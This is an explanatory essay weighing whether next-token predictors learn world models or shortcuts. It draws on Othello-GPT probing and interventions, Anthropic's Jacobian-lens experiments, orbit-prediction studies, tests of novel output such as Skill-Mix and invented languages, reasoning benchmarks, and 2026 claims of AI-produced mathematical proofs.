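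### Objective and mechanism

A language model only assigns probabilities to tokens, so "all it does is predict" is correct as a description of its output. But the training objective doesn't specify how the model computes those probabilities. The model learns a mechanism for doing so, which can't be determined from the output alone.

A program that has memorised the answer to every two-digit sum scores as well on those sums as one that carries digits, but only the program that carries could also solve three-digit sums.

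Training can replace one kind of mechanism with another while the objective stays the same. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on a form of addition in which numbers wrap round to zero at 113, like hours on a clock. It soon got nearly all its training sums right but still failed on sums it hadn't seen, as a memorised table would. Much later in training, its errors on the unseen sums suddenly fell to almost nothing. The researchers found that the network was now adding by turning numbers into rotations around a circle.

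Floridi and colleagues argue that a person who sees smoke infers that there is a real fire, whereas a model given the word "smoke" outputs "fire" because the two words often occur together. A particular model may work that way, but the output "fire" is not evidence for or against it. The term "correlation" is also broad enough to cover almost anything a system can learn from data, including the rules of a board game, which are correlations in the records of play.

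They argue similarly when a model beats people at a reasoning test, suggesting that its training data included many such problems. This is often a reasonable suspicion, but it is a guess about the mechanism until someone checks. They also accept that language models are more than "dumb" parrots and can recombine familiar pieces in new ways, but they prefer to call this statistical inference rather than reasoning. So the disagreement is partly about how the models work and partly about what to call it.

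### Alexander's argument about levels

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander replies that the inference confuses levels of optimization. Evolution shaped all our faculties by selecting for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about sex or even the good marks, job and family that the right answer might lead to. A monk can take a vow of celibacy using a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. Similarly, training on prediction shaped a model's parameters, but the computation inside needn't consist of working out which token usually follows which.

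Alexander admits that this comparison skips a level. Evolution is more like the company that designs a model, and training on tokens is like the learning a brain does during its lifetime. He thinks that learning is also largely prediction, but this claim about people needs its own evidence. The correction doesn't damage his logic, because he needs only one case in which selecting for one thing produced a mechanism that does something else.

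He passes over another difference between evolution and pretraining. Most of the sums a person does don't affect how many children she has, whereas pretraining scores every token. So a model probably has less room than a brain for abilities that don't help with the objective. But being able to add helps a model predict text that contains sums, so scoring every token is no reason to expect a model without arithmetic.

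The argument refutes the inference from objective to mechanism, but it doesn't establish what the mechanism is. Evolution also produced frogs, which snap at a small dark moving object whether or not it is a fly. A frog isn't thinking about reproduction either, and nobody would say it understands what a fly is. Alexander goes beyond his analogy when he adds that the inside of an AI "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". A world model is an internal representation whose parts correspond to parts of some situation, and which the system uses to predict or act. Finding out whether a language model has one requires examining its internals. Even clear evidence of a world model would not persuade someone who thinks that understanding requires experience or intentions that the system understands.

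### What predicting a game record rewards

The board game Othello shows why training on prediction might produce a world model. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The written record of a game lists only the tiles played, such as "F4, F3".

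Suppose a computer generates such records by choosing every move at random from the legal ones. The game starts with black on D4 and E5 and white on E4 and D5, which leaves 60 tiles empty. Black moves first and has four legal moves: C5, D6, E3 and F4. A predictor that has learned nothing gives each of the 60 tiles the same probability, so its penalty on the first move is ln 60, or 4.09. One that gives each of the four legal moves a probability of 1/4 has a penalty of ln 4, or 1.39. No predictor can do better on average, because the computer chooses among the four at random.

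Suppose black plays F4. This traps the white disc on E4 and turns it black. White replies with F3, which traps the same disc diagonally and turns it white again. Black's legal moves are now C5, D6, E3 and F2. The record contains only "F4, F3", so it doesn't show that the disc on E4 has changed colour twice. A predictor that wrongly treated E4 as black would rule out E3, which is played a quarter of the time, and would assign probability to the illegal moves C6 and G2.

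The objective doesn't include tracking a board, but doing so is a good way to reduce the loss. Memorising whole game records won't work because there are far too many possible games. A model trained on ordinary text often gains a similar advantage by tracking whatever produced the text. For example, a model that adds up the prices on a receipt will predict the total better than one that has only learned what totals usually look like.

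All this shows only that a world model would help. Training on prediction rewards a network for tracking the source of the text only where that helps predict the text. Shortcuts may be easier to learn. These are rules that work on most of the training data without tracking what produced it. In Othello, for example, moves next to recently played tiles are often legal, and a network could learn many such rules.

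### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran this experiment in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small, eight-layer GPT-style network, starting from random parameters, on 20 million records of random legal games. The network had a token for each of the 60 playable tiles, but they did not give it the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which tiles were neighbours.

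On games it hadn't been trained on, the network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on far fewer games, from human championships, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network. Its error rate on unseen test games was still only 0.02%. Some test positions may have appeared in training, since different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, but the sequences themselves were new, and they were the network's only input.

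The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They used probes, small classifiers that learn to read some fact from the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Each probe classified a given tile as empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so most of the information came from training.

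These probes were themselves small neural networks, so they may have been working out the board rather than reading it from the network under study. Simpler linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, had error rates above 20% when used to identify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the same network but used probes to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that this brought the error rate of linear probes below 10%. The network had represented the board in a fairly simple form, but relative to the player about to move.

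Finding the board with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it, so Li and colleagues altered the board inside the network. They adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, and repeated this in the following layers so that later computation wouldn't restore the original board. Then they let the network finish its prediction. In the position after "F4, F3", an equivalent edit would change E4 from white to black. If the network works out legal moves from its internal board, E3 should then disappear from its predictions and C6 and G2 should appear.

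The predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, although Li and colleagues claim this control only "in certain situations". This is better evidence than any test score, because nobody had changed the list of moves the network was reading. That list conflicted with the altered board, and the predictions followed the board. For this network, at least, the claim that training on prediction yields only associations between tokens is wrong.

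Othello is a tiny world with exact rules and perfect records, while ordinary text describes a much messier one. Yuan and Søgaard tried larger models, but still only on Othello. With the full set of random games, all seven of the models they tested predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, and for championship games it was between about 22% and 37%.

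Yuan and Søgaard also lined up the internal representations of different models, in some cases with 99% accuracy and no paired examples. They consider this a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on form can't connect words to pictures. But lining up networks trained on the same records shows that they learned similar things, which might be the same shortcuts, so the intervention on the board is more convincing evidence.

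### Rhymes, spiders and line breaks

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, looked inside its large language models to study how they plan rhymes, combine two facts and determine where to break a line.

A line break is a token, so a language model has to predict it like any other. In text with lines of fixed width, the model has to predict where the next break will fall, though its tokens don't come labelled with their lengths. In Alexander's simplified account of what the researchers found, a separate internal signal for every position on a line of 100 characters would take up too much of the model's capacity, and a single number that rose along the line would be too hard to read precisely. Claude uses something in between, a twisting curve in six dimensions, and compares the current position with the expected width by rotating one curve against another. Claude developed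 this way of measuring a line through training on prediction, without anyone designing it.

In July 2026 Anthropic published new versions of all three tests. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens for reading a model's intermediate states. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token, and updates it layer by layer until the last version determines the next prediction. The lens estimates how a small change in an early vector would affect the last ones:

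J = average of (change in final vector ÷ change in vector at an earlier layer)

The average covers a thousand varied prompts and includes effects on current and later tokens. Multiplying a vector by J and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to produce at some point, even if it never does. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these contents to the small part of brain activity that people can put into words.

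The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They swapped the part of the vector that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant", leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

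The vector for "spider" might already contain a trace of "8", in which case the swap would only replace one answer with another. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly at different layers. The animal swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number of legs. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at increasing depths, the order in which a person would calculate them.

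The rhyme test shows that a model that predicts one token at a time can still prepare for later ones. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before Claude had written any of the second line, which turned out to be "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned ending was also influencing the words before it.

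Another experiment tests more directly whether a model relies on shortcuts. If a model had a separate rule of thumb for each question about France, changing one internal item should affect at most one answer. Gurnee and colleagues made the same internal swap of "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all the answers changed to suit China. Across 16 such tasks with countries, months, animals and number words, though, swapping worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The failures may mean that the model was using some other route, or that the lens, which covers only single-token concepts, missed the right representation.

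The same paper contains good evidence that much of a model's work doesn't involve these representations. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, swapping the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" changed the famous author it named in reply to a question from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, when someone asked for the length of a line, the count appeared in the lens and swapping it changed the answer, but the same swap didn't affect where the model broke its own lines. When the researchers removed the ten strongest such concepts at each position across many layers, the model failed nearly every two-step question, but most of its predictions on ordinary text stayed the same.

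A single model can answer one question through an intermediate concept and handle another task by a more automatic route, so a general statement that language models reason, or that they only match patterns, is likely to be wrong about part of what they do. These results come from the company that sells the models. The Claude models in the main experiments had post-training as well as pretraining, so the results can't show which stage produced a given mechanism. Othello-GPT doesn't have this ambiguity because it was trained only on prediction.

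### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

The best evidence on the other side comes from a study of planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position because he had found that its orbit was an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns the law of gravity.

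Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of the planets. On systems it hadn't seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on the true gravitational forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

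In a larger version, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the forces the model predicted. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Five different samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and did not include distance. A comparison model given the masses, positions and velocities directly produced the right law every time.

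Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules rather than one law. Their test is a good one because it requires something that training on orbit prediction doesn't cover. But it may be too hard in one respect, because Newton's force depends on the planet's own mass, which hardly affects its path round a much heavier sun. The records may therefore contain too little information about that mass, although this wouldn't explain a formula that omits distance.

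They also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which looks at how a model extrapolates from a few examples. Imagine someone walking along a line of five positions, starting at the left end. The moves "right, left" and "stay, stay" both bring her back to the start. Researchers give each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and train the model further on a handful of labelled walks. A model that keeps track of position should give those two walks the same label whatever the labels happen to be. The probe measures this in two ways:

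R = share of pairs with the same state that get the same prediction

D = share of pairs with different states that get different predictions

Both R and D matter, since a model that always answered 0 would score perfectly on R and zero on D. A transformer trained on Othello game records scored 0.703 on R, and an untrained one scored 0.708. Training had apparently given the model no tendency to treat two records alike because they led to the same board.

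This result doesn't necessarily contradict Othello-GPT, because the two experiments measure different things. Li and colleagues tested whether a network uses a board when it predicts moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether further training on a new task builds on that board. A network could use a board to predict moves but not build on it in the new task, because a small amount of further training may rely on whichever feature is easiest to use, such as the last move. A low score on the probe therefore doesn't prove that the network had no board. It does show that a board used for one purpose needn't be available for others, and people want that wider availability from a world model in large part.

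Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. When they trained a model to draw the board, it often got some of the discs wrong and yet drew a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. Different boards can allow the same next moves, and training on next-move prediction does little to make a model distinguish between them. The model had kept about as much information about the board as its training objective rewarded. They cite two studies from 2024, one on Othello and one on arithmetic, that examined the inside of the networks and found "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. A network could have both a bag of heuristics and an internal board, since it could work out the colour of each disc by applying hundreds of local rules. It would differ from a network with a coherent world model in positions where those rules fail.

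### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to how the experimenters had set up the task. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated each bin as a token. Each token starts training with its own random vector, so the model has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this layout poorly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the model's token vectors, they got an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. A model that doesn't represent a planet's distance from the sun accurately is unlikely to discover a law that depends on that distance.

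In smaller experiments, they found that doubling the number of bins required a little over twice as much data to keep the map equally good. Making the vectors larger hardly helped after a certain point. So they dropped the tokens and gave the network plain coordinates, adding noise during training so it would learn to recover from its own errors.

Predictions improved, but Newton's law still didn't appear. With the last 100 positions to work from, the network represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). It had become something like Kepler. Liu and colleagues then limited the network to the last two positions, which are enough to calculate the next one by Newton's method:

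next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The planet's current and previous positions give its velocity, and its distance and direction from the sun give its acceleration. The restricted network represented the forces with an R² of about 0.999, but the ellipse with an R² of only about 0.9.

Both networks were trained to predict the next position, but how much of the past they received as input determined which mechanism they learned. This is the experimental counterpart of Alexander's argument, and it counts equally against the assumption that a system that predicts well must have learned the true explanation. The network that fitted ellipses even made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

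Calling that network a mere curve-fitter seems harsh, since an ellipse is a real fact about an orbit, and Kepler described orbits as ellipses without a law of gravity. A network that works out the ellipse and uses it to predict would have a world model by the definition given above, though a narrower one than Newton's. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which showed that the forces and ellipses were present but did not show that the predictions depended on them. They also had to know in advance what to look for, which nobody does in a field whose laws are still unknown.

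### Telling a world model from shortcuts

High accuracy on familiar kinds of data can't show whether a system has learned a world model or shortcuts, since training favours whatever works on that data. A useful test has to include a case where the two would give different results.

| Test | Result expected from a world model | Why the result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new records of a familiar kind | Few errors | Shortcuts may cover nearly all the records |
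| Read the situation from the model's internal states | The probe does far better than on an untrained network | The model may not use the information |
| Change the situation inside the model | The output changes to fit the altered situation | The change may disturb something else that affects the output |
| Train briefly on a new task about the same situation | The model treats inputs alike when they describe the same situation | A model may fail although it uses a world model elsewhere |
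| Predict cases that follow the same laws but break the usual patterns | Few errors | The training data may have contained similar cases |

Changing the situation represented inside the model is the most telling of these when the researchers predict several consequences in advance. A clumsy attempt to turn one disc black might remove a legal move by accident, but it is much less likely to remove E3, add C6 and G2, and leave the other legal moves in place. Changing France to China has the same advantage because the capital, language and continent all have to change together.

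A comet that passes the sun once and never returns would be an informative test for orbits. Its path isn't an ellipse, so a network that fits ellipses should mispredict it, whereas one that computes the sun's pull at each step might still predict it correctly. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with situations outside its training data.

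## Whether language models produce anything that was not in their training text

A network that tracks an Othello board has learned something that was not explicit in the game records. But "parrot" sounds like a complaint about output, that the machine only repeats what people put in. Output can be new in several senses. A string of words is new if nobody has written that exact sequence. A combination of skills is new if, say, a model writes a syllogism about sushi after seeing syllogisms and sushi only separately. A result, such as a proof of an open conjecture, is new if nobody had it before. Both sides often use evidence of one kind of novelty to argue about another.

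### New strings

A language model can easily produce sequences of tokens that were not in its training text. If about 100 tokens would make a plausible continuation at each of ten positions, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, plausible sequences. A large training text has roughly 10¹³ tokens, so it contains at most about 10¹³ runs of ten tokens, or one in ten million of the plausible sequences. A program that could only look up sequences it had seen would nearly always find no match. The figure of 100 is too high for some positions ("Once upon a" leaves little choice), but a lower figure only means that sequences must be longer before the possibilities outnumber the training text. With ten choices per position, fourteen tokens are enough.

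So language models don't merely copy their training text, but they could still be stitching pieces of it together. An n-gram model that picks each word based only on the previous two also produces sentences that nobody has written, though most of them are nonsense.

Language models sometimes copy their training text. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues compared text by GPT-2 and some smaller models with the models' training data. The models' text was less novel than human writing in small-scale structure, such as short word sequences, but at least as novel in overall sentence structure. Occasionally a model reproduced a passage of more than 1,000 words. In 2024 William Merrill and two colleagues built a search tool that finds matches of any length and used it on the Pythia models, whose training text is public. Runs of five or more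 tokens were new less often in the models' text than in text by people. Copying increased with model size and with settings that favoured the most probable tokens.

A model doesn't have room to store all its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so whatever a model retained about them it must have memorized. The researchers put the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 10¹³ tokens could store 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 0.36 bits per token, which is less than the one bit needed to record a coin toss. Ordinary text is predictable enough to compress well, but not to 0.36 bits per token. This calculation extrapolates from models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and it gives only an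 average. A model can still store some texts word for word, especially those repeated many times in its training data.

### The Markov chain claim

In one sense, the Markovian claim on Manheim's list is true, and there is a proof of it. A Markov chain moves from state to state, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state:

P(next state | all states so far) = P(next state | current state)

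Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, showed that any model that writes one token at a time from a limited context fits this definition if "state" means the whole context rather than the last word. Their smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context of up to three tokens, giving 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states. From 010, the model can move only to 100 or 101, because it drops the oldest digit and adds a new one.

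Zekri and colleagues calculate that GPT-3's table of possible moves would have about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries, while its training text had 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. The model therefore has to compute nearly every entry for a context that was not in that text, and calling it a Markov chain does not explain how.

A chess program or a calculator is also a Markov chain if its state includes everything in the computer's memory. The old n-gram models were limited because their states were so short. A model that sees only two words can't make a verb agree with a subject ten words back. People who dismiss a current model as "just a Markov chain" assume it has the same limit, even though it doesn't have the short memory that caused it.

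The same proof also implies that if a model kept writing forever, the influence of the prompt would fade and its text would settle into a fixed long-run distribution. A toy model settled after 300 steps at a temperature of 1, but at 0.2 it still hadn't after a million. The guaranteed speed of settling also falls as the context grows, so the result hardly matters for a chatbot writing a few pages.

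Zekri and colleagues also prompted models from 2023 and 2024 with samples from an unfamiliar Markov chain. The models learned its probabilities better than a frequency-counting method that is optimal in the worst case. This is evidence against the view that language models only count what follows what.

### New combinations of skills

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, designed a test for the second kind of novelty. They listed 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing, and 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor, red herring (a distraction from the question) and modus ponens ("If P then Q; P; so Q"). The test picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model must write a text on the topic that shows all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. With five skills, there are about 79 million possible sets of skills and 7.9 billion possible tasks.

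In one task, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics. Its duellist declared that his victory was as certain as an object's fall to the ground, claimed to be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and said that only uneven ground could defeat him. GPT-4 wrote four sentences when the limit was three, and corrected this when asked to check. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to do a task of this size.

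The argument that such texts are new is a matter of multiplying probabilities. Take a corpus of a million passages in which each of three skills turns up in one passage in 100, and the topic in one in 1,000. If they turn up independently of each other, the expected number of passages with all four is

1,000,000 × (1/100)³ × (1/1,000) = 0.001

so a model that writes one has almost certainly not copied it. In general, with L for the number of sentences in the corpus, p for the average frequency of a skill and q for that of a topic:

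expected matches per combination = L × pᵏ × q

Yu and colleagues estimated these quantities from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. After removing 17 common skills, they put p at 0.0144 or less, q at 0.0022 or less and L at 50 billion or less. By the formula, the share of combinations found in the corpus is then at most 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six. In the strictest version of the test, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of five-skill combinations and 8% of six-skill ones. Even if GPT-4 got every combination in the corpus right, at least 42% of its five-skill successes would be new, as would about 99% of its six-skill ones. (Yu and colleagues claim only that more than a third were new.) For four skills, the formula gives an upper limit above 4, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1.

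The weak point is the assumption that skills occur independently of one another, which the researchers could check only for pairs. A debating manual may well discuss red herrings and modus ponens on the same page. If five-skill combinations were only twice as common as independence predicts, the guarantee for them would no longer hold. The six-skill result has a margin of about 80, which also allows somewhat for GPT-4's training text, which is secret and may be much larger than RedPajama. But that result probably rests on two or three pieces of writing. The researchers ran 100 combinations of each size and for this version counted only those without a common skill, which should leave about a third of them. GPT-4 also had three attempts at each combination, of which the best counted, and it did the grading itself.

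The grading is less of a worry than it sounds. When five language researchers graded some of the answers, their grades differed from each other more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades. The small number of successes is a bigger problem, but it could easily be fixed by repeating the test on a much larger scale.

Some Skill-Mix results also supported the critics. Most models of 2023 could barely combine three skills. LLaMA-2-70B, Meta's best open model at the time, got full marks for 28% of pairs and 2% of triples. Falcon-180B ranked above it on a popular leaderboard but did worse on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspected that developers had been training models on material that resembled the leaderboard's questions. Floridi and colleagues raise the same suspicion about reasoning tests in general, and Falcon's results were some evidence for it in this case.

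### Languages that nobody speaks

Testing models on invented languages is another way to rule out copying. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described such languages to models in plain English, without giving examples of correct answers. They chose the rules so that familiar patterns of letters and words would tend to produce the wrong output. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning, the open model OLMo 2, and a version of Llama 3 that had only been pretrained. Each of the five set-ups attempted each of seven tasks 50 times.

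A model might use rare letter pairs just because they appear in the prompt, so three of the tasks tested for that. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second listed rare letter pairs but still asked for English. The third presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's median story, the rare pairs made up 0% of all letter pairs on the first task, 0.2% on the second and 57% on the third. Llama's figure for the third task was only 0.04%, which the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish from its figure for the second.

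In two more tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When the instructions also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first, all five set-ups produced less similar verbs. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where neighbouring verbs are usually related.

The two hardest tasks were translations. One combined about 15 rules. In its first language, -qw marked the past tense, -jx the present and -kz the future. The second language shifted each ending by one tense, so a model that copied an ending got the tense wrong. The other task had about 17 rules and used numerals and punctuation, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. The median score on this second task, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with reasoning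 occasionally matched an answer key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one of them, which appeared in unrelated contexts. It's hard to see how a model could produce an exact translation from word frequencies alone. The researchers add that they haven't shown reasoning, and that they can't tell from outputs how a model represents the rules.

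The title still overstates the result. The researchers refute what they call the strong hypothesis, that surface patterns explain everything a model writes, but careful critics, including Bender and Koller, don't make so sweeping a claim. The evidence about pretraining alone is also weak, because the one model without post-training mostly failed. It scored better than random strings on the easier translation, but a model that echoed pieces of the prompt might have done so too. The study is a preprint, the first of two parts, and the researchers plan to correct a copying error that changed some of its prompts.

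The models in these two studies are now well behind the best ones. If GPT-4 could combine skills in new ways in 2023, better models don't change that, but later models may not have the failures the studies found.

### Familiar problems with something changed

Critics have documented for years that models do better when a task, or its answer, resembles common text, and the collapse on numerals and punctuation fits this pattern.

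In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A system that relied purely on the rule would be equally accurate on both, because the rule is the same for every message. The same group later tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was likely text.

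Something similar happens in school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned problems from a popular test into templates so that they could vary the names and numbers. Scores fell when they changed only the numbers, and fell much further, by up to 65%, when they added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Numbers in school problems nearly always matter, so a model that uses every number will usually be right, and a good test should expose that shortcut.

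A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), became better known. It used puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step while keeping the rules fixed. Standard models did better than reasoning models on the easy versions, reasoning models did better on the medium ones, and both failed completely on the hard ones. Near the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had tokens left.

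One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes

2ⁿ − 1 moves

so ten discs take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. A single wrong move ruins the solution. A system that knew the method and got 99.9% of its moves right would finish ten discs without an error only 36% of the time, and would practically never finish fifteen. A sudden collapse in the score therefore doesn't show that the system lacks the method.

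In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen further objected that some of the Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits, and that the test had penalized models for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. He also reported that models could write a short program that solved the Hanoi puzzle, even where they failed to list all the moves. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When the river crossings were solvable, the models easily solved very large cases. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, which takes only 255 moves, and the researchers concluded that output limits weren't the whole explanation.

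All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact scores don't describe current systems. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites a newer review from Caltech and Stanford that catalogues reasoning failures. He takes it as a sign that language models are the wrong approach. The catalogue is good evidence that these kinds of failure exist, but it doesn't show how often they happen, and a system with odd gaps can still be very capable. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described the science as "far from settled", which still seems fair.

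### Results that nobody had

High scores on mathematics tests don't demonstrate the third kind of novelty, because the people who set the problems already know the answers. This is true of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% in September 2026. An open problem is a better test, provided nobody has already solved it.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

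The claims of 2026 are much stronger, partly because many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In August, OpenAI released solutions by Astra to ten problems, each unsolved for a decade or more. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no unproved steps. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists Erdős problems 146 and 180 among the results. It states that people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions, but that the model produced the mathematical arguments. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

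Larger claims followed in the autumn, mostly from an unreleased model, and mathematicians have checked them to very different degrees.

| Claim by OpenAI, 2026 | State of checking by November |
|---|---|
| Ten long-standing problems (August) | Lean verifies all ten proofs |
| Navier–Stokes problem (September) | Lean verifies a proof, but an outside team found that it differs from the one in the paper |
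| 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results (October) | Lean covers about 42% of the main results; experts have found errors in some manuscripts |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | OpenAI has released the model's output, and experts are beginning to study it |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (October) | Five physicists have the 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI has not published |

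The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and it carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its answer and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found a mismatch between the Lean code and the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

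A proof can be correct without being new. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. The company denied this. Lean cannot settle the dispute, because it checks whether a proof is valid and does not trace where its ideas came from.

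The October manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The day after releasing them, the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a manuscript may also prove something mathematicians already knew. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings.

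According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Opinions on the writing vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cite other people's work better.

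Even if half the October results failed, the August proofs would still show that a system built on a language model can produce valid arguments for results that mathematicians had sought for years. Using a checker to pick rare successes out of random attempts could not explain this, because a proof of 1,000 tokens with just two plausible choices at each has about 10³⁰¹ possible versions, and blind recombination would never reach a valid one. The average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. A search that short can succeed only if the model's attempts are already close to right.

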